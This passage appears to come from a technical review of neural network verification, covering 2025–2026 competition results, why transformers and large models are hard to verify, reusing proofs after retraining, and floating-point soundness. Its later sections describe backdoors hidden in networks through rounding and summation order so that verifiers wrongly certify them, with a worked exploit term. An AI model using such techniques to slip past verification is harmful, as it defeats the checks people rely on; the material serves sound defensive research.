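That percentage probably understates how often simple bounds suffice on ordinary problems, because several benchmarks leave out the easy cases. The two large image benchmarks, cifar100 and tinyimagenet, exclude every property that plain CROWN could prove, and SuperSimple proved none of the rest. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. It makes sense to try a tool like SuperSimple first, since it either finishes quickly or shows that the problem needs a search.

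The 2025 competition was smaller, with seven tools in the final ranking and 16 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both years. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, overtaken by the newcomer vibecheck and by PyRAT, which had moved from a CPU machine to a GPU machine. The top eight tools in 2026 all used GPU machines, although NNV still does its sound analysis on the CPU. Scores aren't comparable between years because the set of benchmarks changed. For example, the VGG-16 image classifier and the power-grid networks moved from the secondary track to the main one.

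### Why parameter count misleads

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on eight of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Networks in computer systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
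| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| cifar100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs (binarised) | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

α,β-CROWN decided every property of VGG-16, the largest network in the table, but left 77 properties undecided for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Part of the difference comes from the benchmarks' rules. The average time limit was 20 minutes for the VGG-16 properties and 100 seconds for the transformers, and the people who proposed the transformer benchmark had removed the easy cases. Most of the difference, though, comes from what each property allows to change.

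Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change. The network's first layer slides 64 three-by-three filters across the image, so a pixel can affect nine positions per filter, or at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The other neurons in the layer keep fixed values, so the solver doesn't need to approximate them. The affected area grows in later layers.

α,β-CROWN also proved VGG-16 properties that allow the whole image to change, though presumably only by tiny amounts. Three other tools each proved 15 or 16 of the 18 properties, so the result doesn't depend on one program.

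The results for vision transformers are less certain. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN and 111 for vibecheck. On cifar100, however, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Ladner and colleagues warn that the vision transformer benchmark may not expose tools that wrongly answer "verified", because its proposers removed the instances for which an attack had found a counterexample. Until someone confirms ACT's proofs independently, 123 is the safer estimate of how many of the 200 properties solvers can prove.

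### What makes a network hard

As the MIPVerify results showed, the number of unstable neurons matters more than the total. ReluSplitter, a program behind another of the competition's benchmarks, makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on and outputs z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

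has the same value, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. Linear bounds describe the original neuron exactly and the rewritten pair only approximately. Networks of this kind caused no trouble for α,β-CROWN or vibecheck, which settled all 120 instances, but PyRAT settled 94 and Bright 82. Two networks can therefore give identical answers on every input and still differ in how hard they are to verify.

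A solver can sometimes handle a large network if it has few inputs. The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a solver can cut the input region into small squares. Five tools settled all 32 lattice instances. The size of the input set also matters, as the Reluplex tests showed, because a wider set makes more neurons unstable.

Errors in the bounds compound with depth. The first layer of the two-input network in the first section turns x1 and x2 into x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Applying that layer twice just doubles both inputs. After ten applications, the true range of each value is −32 to 32, but interval arithmetic doubles the range every time and gives −1,024 to 1,024. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the general rule that interval width grows like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ depends on the sizes of the weights but not their signs. Linear bounds avoid this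 loss in linear layers, but each unstable ReLU introduces a new error that later layers can magnify.

Transformers are difficult for a different reason. Their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then apply softmax, which turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on x·y are

x·y ≥ x + y − 1
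x·y ≥ −x − y − 1.

At x = y = 0, both lower bounds on the product xy give −1, although the product is 0. Splitting the range of x in half halves the worst error, and splitting both ranges quarters it, but no finite number of splits removes it, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear on each side after one split. The number of products also grows with the square of the input's length, because every part of the input attends to every other.

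The benchmark's vision transformers were designed to be easier to verify. They have only two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input, which adds another nonlinear step, whereas batch normalisation uses fixed numbers once training is over.

### How far an hour of searching goes

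In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, β-CROWN examined roughly 1,800 cases per second on a small image classifier. At that rate, it could examine about six million cases in an hour, enough to try every on/off combination of roughly 22 neurons. A computer 1,000 times faster could cover only about ten more neurons in the same time.

Networks with hundreds of unstable neurons are still within reach, because most cases close after a few splits. Feasibility depends on how early they close, which a team can test with a trial run. The team can take a few typical properties, run an attack to discard the false ones, compute linear bounds once, and see how far each bound falls short of proving its property. If the shortfall is small and the number of open cases starts to fall within minutes, the proof will probably finish. If open cases are still multiplying after an hour, ten more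 hours are unlikely to help. Trying the same property with a smaller input set then shows how much of the guarantee the solver can prove.

### The effect of width

Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark introduced in 2026, comes with unusually good evidence about network width. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, trained three pairs of image classifiers, one wider than the other in each pair, with a method that aims to make robustness provable. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

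| Images and allowed distance | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

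Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts in the first pair and made no difference in the second. Training for a larger distance usually favors stable neurons more strongly, so the extra neurons in the second pair may have added few unstable ones. This training also reduces accuracy, which is about 26 percentage points lower in the second pair than in the first.

In the first pair, the timeouts also make it unclear which network is more robust. The normal network is robust on at least 66.04% of the images, and on 72.62% if every timeout would have ended in a proof. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be the more robust of the two even though α,β-CROWN proved robustness on fewer of its images in the time allowed.

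These figures are also a useful corrective to the competition's, because Kaulen included every test image instead of selecting hard ones. Only 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out, but those runs alone took about 35 days of computing. For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 instances spread across levels of difficulty, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

### Memory

A GPU must hold the network's weights and the variables that describe each open case, and the variables usually take up far more memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran β-CROWN on a digit classifier whose weights take up 1.5 MB. With a batch of 4,096 cases, the slopes that the method tunes for its linear bounds took up about 1.5 GB.

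Peak memory was 212 MB with a batch of 512 cases and 1,537 MB with a batch of 4,096. Each additional case therefore used about 0.37 MB, so a 24 GB GPU, like those in the competition, could hold roughly 65,000 cases of this network at once.

A language model shaped like the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers, each with 3,072 hidden neurons for every token (a word or piece of a word). On a text of 100 tokens, that makes about 3.7 million neurons, 2,400 times as many as in the digit classifier. If memory grows in proportion, each case needs about 890 MB, and the same GPU holds 27 cases instead of 65,000. The weights would take up only 0.5 GB.

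This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the attention products and assumes that the property compares about as many outputs as a digit classifier has. The number of slopes also grows with the number of outputs compared. To prove that the most likely next token stays the most likely, a solver must compare it with about 50,000 others. Handling them all together would take roughly 5 TB of memory per case. Handling them in groups would use less memory but take much longer.

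Attention appears to add a lot to memory use in the vision transformers. One of them has only 0.3 MB of weights, but its peak memory was 1,020 MB in a run that covered 78 cases.

Using more GPUs helps only to a limited extent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing the work between two GPUs. The first splits both the weights and the bound computation. It cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB on a network with one very wide hidden layer, but it loosens the bounds on deeper networks. The second splits only the stored weights and gathers them one layer at a time. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

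Both savings come from runs without branching. When β-CROWN split cases on the digit classifier, the second method used 1,541 MB on each GPU, slightly more than the 1,537 MB used when running on a single GPU. There was also no saving on a convolutional network with 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes.

### Transformers and language models

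Any sound method can produce bounds for a very large network, given enough memory. Interval arithmetic needs little more computation than a few ordinary runs of the model. For a deep transformer, however, the resulting ranges may be too wide to rule out any next token, which makes the bounds correct but useless. The largest model with a proven useful property is therefore a better indication of a solver's reach than the largest model with a sound bound.

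The competition's clearest results for attention are the robustness proofs for the two small vision transformers, which hold when each of the 3,072 pixel values can change by up to 1/255. Larger networks appear in a benchmark of image generators, which have 500,000 to 68 million parameters and are either convolutional or built from vision transformers. Each property requires that when a generator is given a distance to a car, a second network estimates nearly the same distance from the generated image. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved eight of the 21 properties, found violations of twelve, and left one undecided. But only five inputs vary, each within a small range, and the largest generators may be convolutional.

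In the competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, solvers verify two small classifiers but not the language model that produces their inputs. The benchmark's proposers trained the classifiers on the output of Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. One classifier recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. For each sentence, the proposers generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasings, then drew the smallest box around the variants' positions in a 30-dimensional space.

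A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers a network with about 4,000 parameters but not Sentence-BERT, so it guarantees nothing about a rephrasing that falls outside the box. Even within the boxes, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false.

Unlike pixel values, words can't change slightly, so a small region around a word's position may contain no other word. A robustness proof about that region then applies only to the original text. Drawing the box around real variants of the text avoids this problem.

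Researchers have begun to apply sound methods to generative language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method based on zonotopes and notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness because the exact problem is NP-hard. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by the developers of NeuralSAT, also covers zonotopes for large GPT models.

Dropping the search avoids the exponential number of cases but also removes the main way to tighten a loose bound. On cifar100, all 127 of α,β-CROWN's proofs needed more than plain CROWN. A language model has many more layers than those classifiers and multiplies uncertain numbers together at every attention step, so a single pass is likely to prove only properties with very small input sets or very large margins.

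## Verifying again after the model changes

Fine-tuning a network, pruning it or rounding its weights to fewer bits changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies. The new network usually behaves much like the old one, so starting the proof again seems wasteful. How much earlier work a solver can reuse depends on what changed. It can reuse the most when answering several questions about one fixed network, and less when the weights have changed. For a finite-state controller, the change is usually to the specification or the model of the environment.

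Suppose retraining changes one weight of the two-input network, so that z1 = 1.1·x1 + x2. The maximum of y rises from 2 to 2.1, so the bound y ≤ 2.5 still holds, but a solver has to prove it again.

### What a SAT solver can keep

In 2003, Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson described the standard form of incremental SAT solving. For each query, the user gives the solver a list of clauses and some assumptions, which are values that apply to that query only. The solver treats the assumptions as its first guesses. If an assumption contributes to a contradiction, it appears in the learned clause as a condition, like any other guess. The learned clauses therefore follow from the listed clauses alone, so the solver can keep them when the assumptions change.

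Deleting a listed clause requires an extra variable, s. Instead of "a, or b", the user enters "a, or b, or not s" and assumes that s is true. To delete the clause later, the user sets s to false, which satisfies the clause whatever a and b are. Any clause the solver learned from this one also contains "not s", so it is disabled too.

This suits an engineer who adds or removes requirements, but it helps little after retraining, which changes the weights in every neuron's equation. On the two-input network, the solver learned "the second ReLU is on" because y could not exceed 2 with that ReLU off. If the changed weight had grown to 1.6, the clause would be false, because at x1 = x2 = 1 the second ReLU is off and y is 2.6. At 1.1 the clause is still true, but the solver has to check. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) notes the same limit in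 SMT solvers, which reuse what they have learned when constraints are added or removed, but not when the numbers inside the constraints change.

The solver can still use an old clause as a suggestion. To check it, the solver sets the ReLUs in the way the clause forbids and computes a bound with the new weights. If the bound rules out a violation, the clause is valid for the new weights too.

### Many questions about one network

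When the network stays fixed, old clauses can remain valid without being rechecked. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* requires the new query's input set to lie inside the old input set, and its set of forbidden outputs to lie inside the old set of forbidden outputs. A clause learned while testing robustness at a distance of 0.05 is therefore valid at 0.03, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

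The method, built into Marabou, passes the current ReLU settings to a SAT solver as assumptions. On a digit classifier with 512 ReLUs, it cut the average time to search for the largest safe distance around an image from 316 seconds to 234. On 491 queries about a Lyapunov certificate for spacecraft docking, the average fell from 84 seconds to 44. Those queries came from a training loop that changed the certificate after each counterexample, but no clauses carried over from one version of the certificate to the next. The clauses helped only when Marabou split one query's input region into parts.

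Branch and bound allows similar reuse. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes a tool that looks for the pixels a classifier's answer depends on. This takes many queries about one image, so the tool starts later queries from the case splits it made in earlier ones. The paper applies it to networks with about 230,000 ReLUs.

Queries can also share the last part of a proof. Suppose an attacker may repaint any 2 × 2 patch of a 28 × 28 image. The patch has 729 possible positions, and each needs its own proof. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, shorten most of them as follows:

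1. Find the largest small change to all pixels for which the verifier can prove robustness.
2. Take the resulting interval for each neuron at some middle layer, and scale this box to the largest size for which the remaining layers still provably give the right answer. The box is called a template.
3. For each patch position, compute intervals up to that layer. If they all lie inside the template, the proof is finished. If not, continue through the remaining layers as usual.

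With a template at the second of seven layers, 85.6% of patch positions matched the template on a digit classifier, but only 27.1% did on a colour-image classifier of the same shape. Each match lets the verifier skip the remaining five layers. If every layer takes equally long, the speed-up is at most about 2.6 times for the digits and 1.2 times for the colour images, and the time needed to build and compare templates reduces it further.

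Templates can also make verification slower. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) ran 750,000 few-pixel queries on each of several classifiers, with templates at the layers used in earlier work. Verification ranged from 1.9 times faster to 14% slower. They explain that a template must treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any query the template covers. When different queries make different neurons unstable, a template wide enough for all of them is too loose to prove anything. Match rates were usually high for networks trained for provable robustness, but no query matched a template on a colour-image classifier with standard training.

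FastCert runs 200 sample queries per image, then either chooses the template layers or turns templates off. It was 1.13 times faster on average than the fixed policy, and never more than 4% slower than using no templates.

### Carrying a proof to new weights

A template from an old network is valid for a new one only if the verifier can still prove the property for the whole box through the new network's remaining layers. This takes one check per template instead of one per patch. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic's 2022 proof transfer method uses this idea to verify approximate versions of a network, such as quantised ones. According to the later paper by Ugare and colleagues, the method works only with incomplete verifiers and for certain properties, such as robustness to patches, rotations and few-pixel changes.

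That paper's own tool, IVAN, is complete and handles a wider range of properties. It saves the branch-and-bound tree from the old proof, which records which ReLUs the verifier split and in what order. The tree contains no weights, and each split covers both "on" and "off", so the final cases together cover every input for any network with the same architecture. IVAN can therefore go straight to those cases and bound them with the new weights. If a bound is too loose, it splits that case further.

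For the two-input network, the old tree has five nodes, of which three are final cases.

| Final case | Bound on y with the new weight |
|---|---|
| First ReLU off | 2 |
| First on, second off | 2.1 |
| Both on | 2.1 |

All three bounds are below 2.5, so three computations replace five. Skipping the earlier nodes cannot save much more than half, because a tree with n final cases has only n − 1 other nodes.

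To save more computation, IVAN removes splits that barely improved the bound. It scores each split by how much the bound improved in the half that improved less. In the old proof, splitting the first ReLU lowered the bound from 3 to 2 in one half but left it at 3 in the other, so the split scores zero. IVAN would delete it and start by splitting only the second ReLU. Here that adds work, because the new bound with the second ReLU on is 3.1, so the tool has to split again and computes four bounds instead of three.

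Pruning worked much better on larger trees. In the best case, it cut a tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. IVAN also uses the old scores to choose new splits. Across five image classifiers, each with its weights rounded to 16 and 8 bits, reusing the unpruned tree gave speed-ups between 0.75x (a slowdown) and 2.5x, while the full method gave between 1.25x and 4.4x.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Olive, which also looks for the old cases most likely to contain a counterexample. Olive is clearly better than IVAN when the new network violates the property, but equals IVAN when the property holds.

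MILP solvers offer a different kind of reuse, called a warm start, which begins the search from a known good solution. Ugare and colleagues tried this with Gurobi and found no significant speed-up. A likely reason is that a solution is only an input to the network, while a proof needs an upper bound on the output. On the changed network, a warm start at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 immediately gives the best possible output, 2.1, but the relaxed maximum is still 3.1, and the solver has to branch to lower it. Reusing the branching tree would be sound in MILP too, since each binary variable stands for one ReLU, but commercial solvers generally don't let users load an old tree.

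### Bounding the change in the output

If the old proof left a margin, it may be enough to bound how much the output has changed. In the two-input network, the new weight changes z1 by 0.1·x1, which is at most 0.1. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so y rises by at most 0.1. The old maximum was 2, so the new one is at most 2.1, which is within the limit of 2.5. This proof needs no case splitting, but it does need the old maximum. A team that recorded only that y was verified to be at most 2.5 could not make this argument, which is a good reason to store bounds along with verdicts.

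Ugare and colleagues prove a similar result for updates to the last layer. The old tree's verdict stands if the size of the update (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes) is at most

margin / (‖c‖·η).

Here c holds the coefficients of the outputs in the property, and η is the largest possible length of the vector of last-hidden-layer outputs. In the original two-input network, the margin is 0.5, ‖c‖ is 1 and, with exact bounds, η is 2. The output weights can therefore change by a total of 0.25.

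Differential verification extends the idea to changes anywhere in the network. ReluDiff, a tool from 2020, tracks the range of each neuron and also the range of the difference between its old and new values. If a layer's weights change from A to A′ and its input from x to x′, its weighted sums change by

A′·x′ − A·x = A′·(x′ − x) + (A′ − A)·x.

Both terms are small when the update is small. Bounding the two networks separately would lose this advantage. Interval arithmetic bounds the old y between 0 and 4 and the new y between 0 and 4.1, so subtracting the old range from the new one would allow a difference anywhere from −4 to 4.1.

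ReluDiff splits the input set when its bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs is too loose. Its successor, NeuroDiff, scales better by using finer approximations, and the more recent VeryDiff represents the differences as zonotopes. These tools can also prove that a compressed network stays close to the original, even when nobody has specified a property for either network.

Small changes to every weight can quickly use up the margin. Suppose all six weights of the original two-input network move away from zero by 0.1. Each ReLU's input can then rise by 0.2, so the sum of the two ReLU outputs can rise from 2 to 2.4. Multiplying by the new output weight of 1.1 gives a bound of 2.64, which is over the limit. The true maximum is 2.42, so the property still holds, but the old margin is too small to prove it. Five successive updates that might each raise y by 0.1 also use up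 the margin of 0.5, after which someone has to compute the maximum again.

### Changing a controller's specification

Binary decision diagrams (BDDs) make some reuse automatic. A BDD program stores each distinct subgraph once and keeps a table of recent operations and their results. If an engineer changes one part of a system, the functions for the other parts still have the same diagrams, and the program can look up earlier results about them. Changing the order in which the diagrams test variables removes much of this benefit.

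The winning region of a safety game can also be worth keeping, depending on the direction of the change. A stricter rule, or an environment with more possible moves, can only shrink the region. The solver can therefore start from the old region, remove any states that the new rule forbids, and continue until nothing changes. In the buffer that holds three items and receives at most one per round, every level from 0 to 3 is winning. If the limit drops to two items, the solver starts from levels 0 to 2 and needs one pass to confirm that all three are winning. If two items may now arrive per round, starting from the old region saves no work, because the solver still has to remove all four levels one by one.

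A looser specification can only enlarge the winning region. The old controller remains correct, but the solver can't find the new region by starting from the old one, because it would never add the missing states. For example, the buffer's winning region was empty with two arrivals allowed. If the limit drops back to one, the solver has to start again from all the safe levels.

GR(1) specifications combine sets that shrink with sets that grow, so after a single change the solver may be able to reuse only some of them. Tools for full temporal logic are further from this kind of reuse. The sweap experiments showed that a tool can have to start from scratch on each game, even when the games are nearly identical.

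A shield needs no new proof when only the learned policy changes, because its proof never depended on the policy.

### How large an update the methods can absorb

The best evidence on changed weights comes from IVAN's experiments. The table gives IVAN's speed-up over the same verifier starting from scratch, so a value below 1 means reuse made verification slower. In the last three columns, the researchers changed every weight at random by up to the stated percentage.

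| Network | Neurons | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Colour images, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Colour images, wide | 6,244 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
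| Colour images, deep | 6,756 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Most of the benefit is gone once every weight moves by 5%. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% test changes a network more than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning normally does, because those methods often affect some layers much more than others. That may be true, but these experiments cover only rounding and random noise. They don't compare a network before and after another week of training, the case that matters most to a team that retrains regularly.

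The comparison also used a verifier that solves linear programs on a CPU. A GPU bounds many cases at once, so skipping half the nodes would probably save less time there.

A two- to threefold speed-up is still useful to a team whose proof takes ten days and whose model changes every week. It helps much less with verifying larger models. In the worst case, each extra neuron that the solver has to split doubles the number of cases, so IVAN's average speed-up of 2.4 on the image classifiers offsets about one more such neuron.

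None of the networks in these reuse experiments is a transformer. IVAN's approach would still be sound for one, because splitting a range at any number still covers the whole range. But the old splits may suit the updated transformer less well, because the best place to split a product inside an attention layer depends on the weights, while a ReLU always switches at zero. Adding or removing neurons would also be a problem, because the saved tree only works if the architecture stays the same.

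For some properties, a new proof is fast enough that there is no need to reuse the old one. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) computes a Lipschitz constant L for each pair of classes, which limits how fast the gap between their scores can change as the input moves. An image is robust within a distance ε if the winning score leads every other by more than the corresponding L·ε. After an update, the tool recomputes the constants once from the new weight matrices and then needs only milliseconds per input. Murray used it to certify a test set of 500,000 inputs. The method is incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify an input that is robust, and it measures distance as the total size of a change instead of limiting each pixel separately. It also works best on networks trained to keep L small, so the team has to plan for it before training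 starts.

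## Checking that a "verified" verdict is true

A solver can report a false property as "verified" in four ways. The solver's code may contain a bug. Its arithmetic may round a number in the wrong direction. The deployed network may compute slightly different values from the one the solver analysed. Or the solver may have worked correctly on the wrong property or a wrong model of the environment.

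| Cause | How it usually comes to light |
|---|---|
| Bug in the solver | Another tool finds a genuine counterexample |
| Rounding inside the solver | The verdict changes with the solver's precision or tolerance, mostly on properties with a thin margin |
| Deployed network computes differently | The deployed program breaks the property on an input where exact arithmetic does not |
| Wrong property or model | Every check of the proof succeeds, and the system still misbehaves |

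### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Working from left to right, it computes 1000 + 1 − 1000 as 0, because 1001 rounds to 1000. If it computes 1000 − 1000 + 1 instead, it gets 1.

Real floating-point formats behave the same way with larger numbers. Double precision (64 bits) loses the 1 at 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, and single precision (32 bits) loses it at 2²⁴, about 17 million.

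A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. When many processors share the work, the order can change from one run to the next. Because the order affects rounding, one file of weights describes many slightly different functions.

The differences are normally tiny, but someone who chooses the weights can make them large. Suppose an attacker adds this term to the output y of the two-input network:

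1 − (2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³).

In exact arithmetic the term is 0, so y is still at most 2.5. On a double-precision machine that adds from left to right, the bracket is 0 and the term is 1, so y can reach 3.

### Early attacks on exact verifiers

In 2021, two groups published attacks that exploit rounding. Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors in the verifier's MILP solver to hide a backdoor, which is a network behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network.

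*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) tested newer tools against Zombori and colleagues' attack. The attack succeeded against MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use some form of numerical optimisation, but not against DeepPoly, DeepZ or the double-precision version of β-CROWN, which rely on bound propagation. Bound propagation can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact value.

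### A correct proof about a different network

Careful rounding solves only part of the problem, because the deployed network does not compute the exact value. Szász and colleagues show this with a neuron that sums 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³. A verifier that adds the terms in that order never has to round, and it concludes that the result is exactly 512. A machine that starts from 2⁵³ and then adds the ones loses each 1 to rounding, so it ends with 0 after subtracting 2⁵³.

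Szász and colleagues prove that if a machine may add numbers in any order, there is always some sum and some order for which careful interval arithmetic misses a value that the machine can produce. A verifier could avoid this by following the order that gives the most extreme result, but they suspect that finding this order is NP-hard. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always find it.

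To test real tools, they built backdoors of this kind into a digit classifier, whose accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11% when a backdoor is active. They ran the networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. One order-sensitive backdoor was active in five of the eight. With PyTorch on a GPU, it was active for single images but not for batches of ten. A second was active in only one environment, and the backdoor with 512 ones was not active in any.

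Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations detected the first backdoor and four detected the second. None detected the backdoor with 512 ones or a backdoor that activates when the deployed network's precision differs from the verifier's.

The result for the 512 ones mainly shows a limit in what the proofs cover, since no tested machine triggered that backdoor. The precision result is more worrying because verifying in double precision and deploying in single precision takes no unusual hardware, and that mismatch was enough to trigger a backdoor.

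### Ordinary weights and hostile weights

Murray provides the best evidence on how much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The experiments used an existing Lipschitz-based certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness, so neither a bug nor rounding in the certifier should explain a false certificate. Murray found false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers, but only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray also searched among real images at the distances researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found none.

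Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision, adding such a large number rounds away the small digits that carry the signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On a colour-image classifier modified the same way, at least 370 were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

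If a team trained the network itself and the margins are comfortable, rounding is unlikely to overturn a proof. But a network from an unknown source could contain a backdoor that exploits rounding, which a proof about exact arithmetic would not rule out.

### Ways to include the rounding

The simplest remedy is to calculate how large the rounding error can be and require a margin that exceeds it. When a machine adds n numbers, the error is at most about

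(n − 1) · u · (sum of the absolute values),

whatever the order, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the neuron with 512 ones, the bound is about 1,026. That covers the wrong answer of 0, but it is so wide that the verifier could prove very little. For a single-precision neuron that adds 1,000 numbers no larger than 1, the bound is about 0.06. Later layers can magnify the error, and a verifier has to carry it through all of them.

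Murray's own certifier works on this principle. A floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The certifier therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and requires the winning score to lead every other by more than

L·ε + (the most that rounding can change the lead anywhere within ε).

Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had refuted. It also certified almost as many images as the exact method on every model except the CIFAR-10 colour-image model, where using measurements from a double-precision run recovered most of the shortfall. On five image models, it was more than ten times faster than ERAN, the only other public tool of this kind for networks of that size. It verified more images than ERAN on four of the models and almost tied on the fifth. The theory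 has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that issues the certificates does not, so it could still contain a bug.

MILP needs separate fixes for rounding in the solver and rounding in the deployed network. Neumaier and Shcherbina described a fix for the solver in 2004. A linear programming bound is a weighted sum of constraints, and any non-negative weights on the inequalities give a valid bound. A program can therefore take the solver's approximate weights and recompute the sum with careful rounding. An error in the weights then makes the bound looser but never false. For the deployed network, the encoding can give each neuron an extra variable for its rounding error, limited by the formula above. This makes the relaxation looser and the search harder.

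Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers describe the tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. In the 2026 competition it ran on a GPU machine, so that claim may not cover all its results there. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT.

Changing the deployment may be easier. If the machine always adds in the same known order, bound propagation can follow that order with the same precision and rounding, so that the proof covers the deployed network. Integer arithmetic removes the problem, since integers add up to the same sum in any order unless the sum overflows.

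### Finding bugs in verifiers

Most benchmarks cannot reveal a false proof, because nobody knows the right answer to the hard cases. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition address this. The SAT ReLU networks encode 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so the correct verdict is known in advance. SoundnessBench has 60 properties, some with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding, and a tool that returns "verified" for a property with a planted counterexample has a bug.

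ReluSplitter, the program that makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute, can also be used to test verification tools. The original and altered networks must get the same verdict, so if a tool proves a property for one and refutes it for the other, one of its answers is wrong.

The verifier ACT includes a simpler check, which runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the computed values lie within the claimed bounds. If a faulty rule put z1 in the two-input network between −1 and 1, the input x1 = x2 = 1 would expose the error, because z1 is then 2. The check catches an error only if at least one sample produces a value outside the bounds.

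Deng and colleagues found a bug in auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN, by comparing its verdicts with those of other tools. For some of their few-pixel properties, auto_LiRPA reported "verified" even though other tools had counterexamples. The method is sound, but the code for few-pixel changes is written for input values between 0 and 1, and many networks rescale their inputs to a different range. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 and can range from −2 to 2. The code lets it rise by at most 0.5, but it can actually rise by 1.5. The faulty code handles only few-pixel properties, so the bug does not affect α,β-CROWN's proofs of ordinary robustness.

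### What the competition's error counts mean

Ladner and colleagues list "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for each tool, where CE stands for counterexample. Agate has 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2. CORA and α,β-CROWN have one each, and the other five tools have none.

These counts can include mistakes that would not lead anyone to trust an unsafe network. A tool gets a penalty for a false proof, but also for correctly reporting a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, or for reporting a violation that does not exist.

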